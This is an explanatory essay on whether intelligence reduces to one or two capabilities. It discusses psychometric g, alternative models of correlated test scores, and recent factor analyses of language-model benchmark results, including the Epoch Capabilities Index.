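# Whether intelligence reduces to one or two capabilities, and why AI research studies capabilities in isolation

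## What it would mean to reduce intelligence to one or two capabilities

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether intelligence is one thing or many. Some hold that one or two processes or quantities account for all of it, such as searching through possibilities, learning, or acting to collect reward. Others hold that intelligence consists of many capacities that work only in combination. The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because it affects what researchers would have to build to make a machine intelligent. It is also hard to follow, because the claim that intelligence "comes down to" something can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one of them in support of another.

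A chess program can beat every human player and be unable to do anything else. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI for policymakers, gives chess as an example of narrow AI, meaning a system for one specific task or a few very similar ones. A person who plays chess badly and manages a household would lose every game to this program. But she keeps a budget, cooks, notices that a child has a fever, argues with a plumber over a bill and rearranges the day when the car won't start. Most people would call her the more intelligent of the two.

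A person who plays chess badly but can budget and cook has something that a winning chess program lacks. She may have more of a single quantity, of which the program has very little even though it wins. She may have one process, such as a way of learning from whatever happens to her, that produces both her budgeting and her cooking. Or she may have many separate capacities besides chess. We cannot tell from this example alone which explanation is right.

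### Tasks, capabilities and general intelligence

A task is a piece of work with a condition for success, such as winning from a given chess position. A capability is what a system can reliably do across a class of tasks; older texts also call it a capacity, an ability or a faculty. A skill is a capability over a narrow class of tasks, usually one acquired through practice or training. A component is a part of the mechanism that produces a system's behaviour, such as the routine in a chess program that lists the legal moves. Components and capabilities need not match one to one, because a component may serve several capabilities and a capability may need several components.

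General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. It comes in degrees, and the household manager has an ordinary amount. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means something more demanding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A four-year-old has some general intelligence but would fall far short of that standard.

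Capabilities can't be observed directly, so people infer them from what they can see, such as moves, answers and finished meals. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a regularity in behaviour that appears only over many test items of similar structure. One wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the question may have been ambiguous, the model's output may vary by chance, or the scoring software may have misread a correct reply. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it). High scores can also mislead, because a model that saw the test questions during training gets an inflated score, which may reflect memory more than the capability the test is meant to measure.

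Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, gives this inference a mathematical form. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks. In the standard model they start from, the probability of success on an item is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a fixes how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. With a set to 1, a system two units above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time and a system two units below it about 12%. The value of θ comes from working backwards, by finding the number that makes the observed successes and failures most probable.

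The formula assumes that more capability never hurts. Other traits, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call propensities, can hurt when a system has too much or too little of them. Suppose a system must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the $500 gamble and a timid one takes the $10, and both choose wrongly even if their arithmetic is flawless. A system can therefore fail without lacking a capability, which is one more reason for caution about the inference.

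The number of capabilities that a test reveals also depends partly on the tester's statistical model. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, gives the example of a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) whose questions mix spelling, phonology and causal reasoning. An evaluator who reports the average score treats the benchmark as measuring one capability, while one who estimates mastery of each skill from the same answers finds three. This choice hardly matters for the chess program, because anyone can find out how well it plays by having it play. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports the view of José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher on AI evaluation, that testing by task suits specialised systems of this sort, while more general systems call for tests of underlying abilities. There is no complete list of the household manager's tasks, so a tester has to infer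 how well she could do the missing ones.

### Three kinds of reduction

Reduction by score is the claim that one number summarises performance across many tasks and can be used to predict most of it. Reduction by mechanism is the claim that one or two processes inside the system produce all its capabilities. Reduction by definition is the claim that intelligence is one quantity, whatever produces it.

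A single score can be useful even when no single mechanism produces it. A car's top speed, for example, helps a buyer predict how the car will do on a motorway or a long hill, but it depends on the engine, gearing, tyres and body shape together. Psychologists have a score of this kind in the general factor, the statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation among mental test scores.

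A single mechanism can also produce different skills without there being a single score that predicts performance across them. Engineers can use one learning rule, a procedure for adjusting a network's connections after each error, to train one network to translate French and another to find tumours in scans. Each network does well at its own task and is useless at the other's, so no single score for either network predicts how well it will do on both tasks.

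Intelligence can also be reduced to one capability by definition, just as a sports federation can define all-round athletic ability as the points total in the decathlon. That definition is clear, but it doesn't imply that any one organ produces the total. Nor can anyone work out an athlete's javelin distance from the total, because two athletes can reach the same total with different results in the individual events. The best-known definition of this type in AI comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

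In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) take a similar approach but would rather drop the word "intelligence" from AI evaluation. They define the generality of a model M as its expected performance over a range of tasks, E[f(t)], where f(t) is the model's score between 0 and 1 on task t, and the average is weighted by how likely each task is to come up. The formula contains no hidden trait, but the average conceals how scores vary across tasks. A model that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three equally likely tasks has the same average as one that scores 0.6 on each. For this reason, Dhar and colleagues add a measure of how success spreads over easy and hard tasks.

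To show that breadth does not require a trait, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises average performance over all the sports and succeeds. The second prepares the robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" that produces all the performances, and finds that no such quantity can meet the sports' conflicting demands. The story shows that a score needs no single cause. But it is a weak argument against a single cause, because the third engineer's failure is stipulated. The successful robot also learns an internal representation that transfers across all the sports, which a believer in athletic intelligence might well cite as evidence for it.

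Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, give a reason to define intelligence separately from its mechanism. They define it as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, which a system can have even when it is not performing them, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. If intelligence were a mechanism, they argue, two people with differently organised brains would have different intelligences for that reason alone. A defender of the mechanism view can answer that both brains fit a more abstract description, and that they are intelligent because they fit it. Barack and Jaegle reply that systems fitting different abstract descriptions may also behave equally intelligently. The definition does not settle whether they do, which is a question for research on actual brains and machines.

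### Two versions of the composite view

People who reject reduction also disagree among themselves. Some see intelligence as a list of independent capacities, so the household manager could lose her sense of direction without any change in her arithmetic or cooking. Others think the capacities are coupled, meaning that they depend on one another and fail when separated. If she could no longer remember what she did an hour ago, her cooking and budgeting would suffer even though her arithmetic was intact.

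Barack and Jaegle have a simple model of the coupled case, a system of a battery, a wire and a bulb socket that can light any bulb screwed into it. They check each part and each pair of parts, and none can light a bulb. The battery can produce current and the wire can conduct it, but neither has part of the ability to give light. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) makes the same point about capabilities in AI systems. If an engineer draws each capability as a dot, with an arrow from one to another whenever having the first is enough to get the second, the diagram cannot represent two capabilities that together produce a third which neither produces alone. A checklist of capabilities cannot represent this either.

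However, the bulb example also shows that parts that do nothing useful separately can still be studied separately, provided we know the rules by which they combine. An electrician who knows the battery's voltage, the wire's resistance and the bulb's rating can work out, without assembling anything, whether the bulb will light. So a claim about what intelligence is does not by itself determine how to study it.

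In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, a paper from the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2026) note that researchers often hold one view of what intelligence is while using methods associated with the other. Someone may believe in a universal process and still test domain by domain, because universal measures are not feasible yet. Someone else may believe in many separate forms of intelligence and still break each one down into its algorithms.

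| | Studies whole systems | Studies parts |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that intelligence reduces to one or two things | Trains one general-purpose model and tests it in many domains, expecting the same process to show up in all of them | Tests one domain at a time, for want of a workable universal measure |
| Believes that intelligence is a composite | Tests the assembled system in its normal surroundings, expecting the parts to behave differently elsewhere | Models one algorithm at a time, such as logical reasoning or inferring another person's goal, and hopes to join them later |

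### Realism and pluralism about intelligence

Oldenburg and colleagues describe two broad camps in AI research. Those they call intelligence realists believe that a single computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover this process, and that researchers can meaningfully rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Intelligence pluralists deny all three claims. They think that intelligence consists of many processes with no common scale, that each process makes sense only within the surroundings and evolutionary history that shaped it, and that comparing the "intelligence" of different systems is impossible or meaningless.

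This description of realism combines reduction by mechanism with reduction by score. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that believing intelligence is real is separable from believing it is single, but they hold that the two beliefs go together in AI research, and they give examples from the literature. The camps are hard to tell apart, however, because few researchers state a view on the nature of intelligence. Oldenburg and colleagues therefore infer researchers' views from their methods and interpretations. Judging by method alone would misplace half the people in the table above. For example, a team that averages scores across domains may believe in a universal process, or may just want a convenient summary.

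Realists and pluralists disagree most visibly over scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and computing power. Realists see larger models improving on many kinds of task at once and take this as a sign of convergence on one underlying process. Pluralists see the same curves as optimisation for the benchmarks that people happened to choose. They argue that a large enough body of text contains patterns that help with many kinds of question, and that a model can exploit these patterns without any general ability to reason. Average performance would rise under either account, so researchers cannot tell from the curve alone whether one process is improving or many separate ones are.

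Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the clash with *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues called GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), in which Melanie Mitchell warned against treating narrow successes as first steps towards general intelligence. The two papers are not quite competing readings of the same data, since Mitchell wrote two years before GPT-4 came out. Oldenburg and colleagues give a better example when they discuss emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough. Some researchers think these leaps are real, while others attribute them to pass-or-fail scoring, which makes smooth improvement look abrupt. Anyone with the model outputs can partly test this by rescoring them on a finer scale to see whether the jump remains, though that would not settle whether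 the model is "really" doing arithmetic.

Pluralists cite the desert ant, which forages over ground with few landmarks. It finds its way home by path integration, keeping a running total of the distances and directions it has travelled. An ant that has gone 30 metres east and then 40 metres north can use this total to head straight back to its nest, 50 metres away. The same method would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where steering by landmarks would work better. Pluralists conclude that the best way to navigate depends on the setting, and so there is no universal optimum for intelligence to approximate.

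Realists answer that ants and humans both solve the problem of planning a path under uncertainty and only implement the solution differently. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is a label that human observers apply to the ant's behaviour afterwards. Oldenburg and colleagues then describe the ant as following chemical gradients, which is a different mechanism from the one they began with. The switch matters because an animal that only follows a scent can plausibly get home without solving any geometrical problem. Path integration is much harder to describe that way, because it computes a direction home from distances and headings. The ant is therefore good evidence that the best method depends on the terrain, but poor evidence that ants and people have no problem in common.

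Full pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues themselves point out. If each system counts as intelligent by the standards of its own niche, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes some systems from others. They suggest that pluralists would do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents or how efficiently it uses its resources.

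A less strict composite view holds that the capacities are many and that their interaction matters, but still lets people compare two systems one capacity at a time. If one system does at least as well as another on everything and better on something, it ranks higher on any reasonable weighting. This rule cannot rank the household manager above the chess program, because the program wins at chess. Anyone who calls her more intelligent has already decided that one game counts for less than everything else she does, and a strict pluralist has no scale for making that decision.

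## What a general factor in test scores shows

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. The correlation between two tests is a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other, and 0 when there is neither tendency. Spearman's correlations were positive, but they could have been negative. If people had a fixed amount of effort to divide between arithmetic and vocabulary, those who were better at one might well have been worse at the other.

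Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. They have found it many times since, in different populations and with different sets of tests. Spearman proposed that one hidden quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, caused it. Hardly anyone now disputes the correlations, but psychologists still disagree about whether g causes them.

### How to compute a general factor

The simplest method is principal component analysis. We first standardize each test by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance of 1, so K tests have a total variance of K. Next we take a weighted sum of each person's scores, choosing the weights so that the sums vary as much as possible from person to person. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or we could increase the variance just by using bigger weights.) This weighted sum is the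 first principal component. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and dividing that by K gives the share of the total variance it accounts for.

Suppose four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. Nothing distinguishes one test from another, so each gets the same weight, 1/2. The four tests then contribute 1/4 each to the variance of the total, which makes 1. There are also twelve ordered pairs of different tests, and they contribute 1/4 × 0.5 each, which makes 1.5. The variance of the first component is therefore 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. The same reasoning for K tests that all correlate at r gives

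share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The other components split the remainder equally, so in this example each of the three accounts for 12.5%.

The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of tests as well as on their correlations. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the share is 75% for two tests and 55% for ten, so percentages from short and long batteries are not directly comparable. Four uncorrelated tests still give 25%, and they give more in a small sample because some tests will correlate by chance and the first component captures that correlation. When all the correlations are positive, the first component's weights must mathematically be positive too, so positive weights are not extra evidence of a general ability.

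Factor analysis, which is closely related to this method, separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test, such as measurement error, and uses factors to explain the shared part. A test's loading measures how strongly it depends on a factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the first component's usual share of variance in human test batteries at 40–60%.

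### Three ways to get the same correlations without g

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a positive manifold can arise in a mind with no general capacity. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small elements, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to her strength in any other. Each test uses a random 500 of the elements, and the score is the sum of her strengths in them. Two tests share about 250 elements. Their covariance is proportional to 250 and the variance of each to 500, so the expected correlation is 250/500, or 0.5. Four such tests have the same table of correlations as the worked example, so their first component accounts for the same 62.5% of the variance.

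The same table results if each score is the sum of g and a part that is specific to that test and varies as much as g. Someone who has only the correlations can't tell which of the two minds produced them.

Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, starts with abilities that are independent and lets them help each other grow. A large vocabulary helps a child follow a science lesson, and the science lesson teaches her more words. In a simplified version with two abilities, each one settles at the level

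x₁ = k₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = k₂ + m·x₁

where k is the level the ability would reach alone and m is the strength of the help. If the two values of k are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the abilities works out at 2m/(1 + m²). With m at 0.25 this is 0.47, so fairly modest help produces a correlation close to Thomson's.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Thomson's model, but the overlap is not random. Every test requires several processes. Some, such as mentally rotating shapes, matter only for one kind of material, while others, such as keeping a goal in mind or remembering an intermediate result, matter on almost every test. A weakness in one of these widely used processes limits a person's scores on many tests, however good she is at the rest. The household manager from the previous section would make mistakes in both her budget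 and a complicated recipe if she kept losing track of where she was. A believer in g could reply that these widely used processes are g. Kovacs and Conway would answer that there are several of them and that different tests use them in different proportions.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. Thomson, van der Maas and colleagues, and Kovacs and Conway all accept some form of psychometric g but deny psychological g.

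### The case for a causal g

Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of g, thought it reflected a physical property of the brain, such as its processing speed or efficiency. The strongest evidence for his view is that g hardly depends on which tests a psychologist chooses. Krakauer cites work in which g factors from separately constructed batteries, with tests of ostensibly different abilities, correlated at more than 0.95. g also predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. Researchers have even reported a g factor in mice, where schooling cannot explain it.

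This is good evidence that g is more than an accident of test selection, but Thomson's model also predicts that batteries will agree. If two batteries have n tests each, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, both within and across batteries, their total scores correlate at n/(n + 1). That is 0.80 for four tests, 0.91 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. Thomson's tests meet this condition if both batteries sample the same 1,000 elements. Each test samples a random half of the elements, so with enough tests, any battery's total is close to the sum of all of them. The near-perfect correlation therefore suggests that the batteries measure the same overall quantity, but that quantity could be either a single capacity or the sum of 1,000 separate elements.

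The theories differ more clearly about what happens when an ability changes. If mutualism is right, teaching someone vocabulary should eventually improve her other abilities. On Thomson's model, it should raise her scores only on tests that share the elements she trained. If g is a single cause, practice on one test may not change g, but speeding up the brain should raise every score roughly in proportion to that test's loading on g. Scores from a single round of testing can't show which of these predictions is right.

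### Carroll's three levels

Real tests don't all correlate equally. Suppose two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.7, two puzzle tests do too, and each vocabulary test correlates with each puzzle test at 0.4. The average correlation is still 0.5, and the first component still accounts for 62.5% of the variance. But the second component now accounts for 22.5%, and it separates people who are relatively good at vocabulary from people who are relatively good at puzzles. The first component's share alone doesn't show that the tests fall into two groups.

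John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies arranged abilities in three levels. Narrow abilities are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned), are in the middle. g is at the top and accounts for the correlations among the broad abilities. In this scheme, someone who finds one factor and someone who finds eight may be describing different levels of the same data. Other researchers have since built an AGI score on Carroll's hierarchy.

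### AI models as test-takers

The same methods work with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Ryan Burnell and colleagues were the first to try this, in 2023, with 29 language models. They found three correlated factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size (the number of adjustable values in the network). The three-factor model fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards, which Burnell and colleagues put down to the small sample.

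In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, which left 591. They tried to sort the benchmarks into broad abilities of the kind Carroll described, but could not get an acceptable fit. They did get an acceptable fit with a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. According to Krakauer, they preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" because the general factor resembled crystallised knowledge and they saw little evidence of fluid reasoning.

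Three correlated factors can be consistent with one general factor, because we can analyse the correlations between factors to extract a more general one. This is how Carroll's hierarchy came to have g at the top.

More recent models show the general factor too. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 language models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance and on which every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They concluded that many benchmarks measure much the same thing, and built NeuroCognition to measure something else. It adapts three tests that psychologists use on people: Raven's matrices, where the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern; a search for tokens hidden in boxes; and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning.

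The overall NeuroCognition score still correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks across ten models, but the image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09. That version may measure an ability that the general factor doesn't capture. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another benchmark of abstract puzzles, though only six models had scores on both. The samples are too small to be confident of this. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true one of nearly 0.7.

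Haznitrama and colleagues also found that people and models have difficulty with different things. People averaged 81% on Raven's matrices with images but only about 44% on similar puzzles that used strings of symbols, whereas models tended to do better with text. In the box search, people mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had already opened, but several models did badly with images even when they were given the full history of moves. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had trouble with roughly the same versions of the tests as people did. So even if models have a general factor, it may not be the same as the human one.

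Kearns analysed the largest sample, 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems that were once difficult for language models. In a standard factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained. But the correlations between tasks ranged from 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up facts in a list, to 0.11, between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying.

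Kearns chose how many factors to keep by parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those of random data of the same size. Kearns found five factors, whereas Haznitrama and colleagues had found one by the same method. The two results are compatible, because a large sample can reveal small factors that noise would hide in a sample of 156. However, Kearns kept nearly every model on the leaderboard, while Ilić and Gignac had discarded most of theirs as redundant. Kearns's 4,395 models therefore probably include many near-copies and amount to fewer independent cases.

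*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a weaker first component, which explains about half the variance in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Many of the models had not been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which may have affected the size of both components.

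Average correlations are easier to compare than shares of variance, because they don't depend so directly on how many tests there are.

| Study | Models | Average correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 0.73 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 0.64 |
| Krakauer, eight benchmarks | at least 5 per pair of benchmarks | 0.82 |
| Epoch AI, 17 benchmarks | at least 5 per pair of benchmarks | 0.73 (median) |

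If models had a separate mathematical capability, we would expect mathematics benchmarks to correlate more with one another than with other benchmarks. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, so the category makes only a small difference.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes a single score for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to compare models released years apart. No single benchmark can do this for long, because early models all score near zero on a hard benchmark and later models all score near 100% on an easy one. They therefore give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. These replace θ, b and a in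 the formula from the previous section, which now predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of its chance of success on one question.

They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values of C, D and α that best reproduce those scores. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they were tested on. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula would predict a score of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

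Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot really capture what a model can do, but they assumed it could for simplicity, to see how well they could predict benchmark scores. The predictions did quite well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the errors formed a pattern. Claude models beat their predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several fell short on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies are optimising for different things.

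The size of a unit on the index is arbitrary, because doubling every C and D and halving every α would not change any prediction. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals depend on the modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as a rise from 115 to 130. The objection seems right, because a curve of a different shape could stretch the top of the scale relative to the bottom and still put the models in the same order. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the distances between scores.

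Some outside evidence suggests that the distances are meaningful. METR, which tests AI models, estimates how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to a given level. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length.

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. A highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is excellent in its own field, and the chess program from the previous section would get a very low one.

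### Whether the factor is weakening in newer models

Krakauer asks whether the general factor has changed as developers have changed how they build models. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but only 42% of the scores are available. Nineteen models have complete results on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). The first component accounts for 90% of the variance in these results.

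Much of that could be progress over time. A group of children aged five to fifteen would show a very strong general factor, because the older children would do better at everything. Krakauer therefore fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and keeps only each model's distance above or below the line. All ten correlations remain positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component falls to 77%, which matches the formula for equal correlations, (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5. So models that score above the trend on one benchmark tend to score above it on the others. However, a straight line may not remove all of the trend, since benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve.

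Krakauer also groups the models by period and computes the first component for each period, using four benchmarks (all but GPQA Diamond). The last column below gives the share of variance that the first component exceeds one time in twenty when the scores are shuffled, which removes any real correlation between benchmarks.

| Release period | Models | Share of first component | Shuffled scores exceed this 5% of the time |
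|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% | too few models |

Krakauer links the fall from 92% to 64% to the arrival of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension may be appearing, with depth of search at one end and breadth of recall at the other, but acknowledges that the result is only descriptive. The 64% comes from only four models. When the scores of seven models are shuffled, the figure reaches 64% one time in twenty, and chance correlations are stronger with four models. The 64% is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none at all.

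The evidence for the second component is no stronger. Krakauer gives its eigenvalue as 1.88, but the eigenvalues of four tests must add up to 4, and the first component's 64% share accounts for 2.56, leaving at most 1.44. The published figures for the other periods are too high by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, and the same correction here reduces 1.88 to about 1.41. Shuffled scores from seven models produce a second eigenvalue above 1.51 one time in twenty, so 1.41 is within the range expected by chance. In all seven samples large enough for parallel analysis, Krakauer found a significant first component but no significant second one.

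The evidence is better for a smaller decline, which is the "fall" in the paper's title. On the five-benchmark battery, the first component falls from 92% for the seven models released up to March 2024 to 77% for the seven released from April to September 2024. Krakauer argues that the models really diverged as companies began to specialise, because models released so close together have almost no time trend to remove. However, the earlier period lasts thirteen months and the later one six, so general progress could have inflated the 92% more than the 77%. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods. As models approach the maximum on a benchmark, their scores differ less and chance errors matter more, which weakens the correlations even if the models have not specialised.

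Krakauer also argues that the general factor conceals trade-offs, such as one between knowledge and programming. After the first component is removed from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. But almost any five benchmarks with nearly equal loadings would give that result. With equal loadings, removing the first component amounts to subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. Each model's remainders must then add up to zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. If the remainders vary equally on every benchmark, their average correlation is −1/(K − 1) for K benchmarks, or −0.25 for five. The average of −0.24 is therefore weak evidence of trade-offs.

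Individual pairs differ a good deal from −0.25. The remaining correlation is +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and +0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, but −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Removing only the time trend from the scores avoids the arithmetic problem and leaves the same grouping. GSM8K then correlates at 0.90 with HumanEval and at 0.47 with GPQA Diamond. So there may well be groups of benchmarks beneath the general factor, as in Carroll's hierarchy. But if being good at one thing came at the expense of another, we would expect negative correlations in these scores, and even the lowest is clearly positive.

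Krakauer also finds a sign of change in the weights that make up the first component. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the sample turns the component by 6.4 degrees, which Krakauer interprets as a change in models' general intelligence as they have come to rely on tools. But the old and new directions are almost the same (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.994), and removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turns the component by 5.6 degrees, more than removing any other model does. The turn seems more likely to come from one unusual model having a lot of influence on a sample of 19.

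### What else could make AI scores rise together

Release dates affect every study that mixes old and new models. Epoch AI points out that METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models released so far apart in the same order. Krakauer's correction suggests that release dates account for part of the general factor but not most of it.

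Model size is another possible explanation for the general factor. It explains some of the factor, but most remains after accounting for size. Kearns predicted each model's score on each of 19 tasks from its size, then correlated the parts of the scores that size did not predict. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total.

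Kearns nevertheless concludes that the dominant factor is a proxy for size, because a statistical model that includes size replaces it with three more even factors, which explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But this model also differs from the standard one by transforming the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship between capability and performance. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformation but without size, and its factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation broke up the dominant factor, and including size made almost no difference.

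It is also unclear whether we should subtract the effect of size. If larger models do better because size gives them a more general ability, subtracting its effect removes some of the ability we are trying to measure. But the number of adjustable values is an incomplete measure of scale, because two models of the same size can be trained with very different amounts of data and computing power. Correcting for those differences too might reduce the correlations further.

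Shared training data could have a similar effect. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which Krakauer notes could produce correlations without any shared mechanism. This would resemble Thomson's model, with patterns in the text as the elements. Each benchmark would require some of these patterns, so a language model that had absorbed more of them would tend to do better on every benchmark. None of these studies varied the training data while holding everything else fixed, so we can't tell from them how much of the factor comes from shared data.

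Developers' choices may also contribute to the general factor, because companies know which benchmarks people use to compare models and can work on all of them at once. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and models improve at all of them only because customers want them all and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

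There are historical examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text and then outperformed specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI itself says that one borderline component is weak evidence. A better test would check whether an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for correlates with the general factor, but outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they would struggle to tell which benchmarks are unusual.

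These studies give fairly good direct support for reduction by score, one of the three kinds of reduction described in the previous section. One number predicts much of a model's performance on commonly used benchmarks, though it misses differences between companies' models and possibly some visual reasoning. The studies are not evidence for or against reduction by definition, because whether to define intelligence as this number is a decision about how to use the word.

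Correlations between test scores are also weak evidence about reduction by mechanism. Several mechanisms can produce the same correlations, as Thomson showed. A factor also describes how test-takers differ, and a mechanism they all share equally cannot make them differ. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and they all start by learning to predict text. That procedure might be responsible for nearly everything they can do, or for little of it, and the correlations between their scores could be the same in both cases. To find out what the procedure contributes, researchers would have to change it and see which capabilities change.

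## Arguments that search, learning or reward is enough

Test scores can't show whether one mechanism produces all of a system's capabilities, but AI researchers have argued for particular mechanisms on other grounds. Search was the favourite in the 1950s and 1960s. Later researchers proposed search combined with learning, and then the pursuit of reward. Supporters of each could point to programs that used it and did surprisingly well.

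### Search

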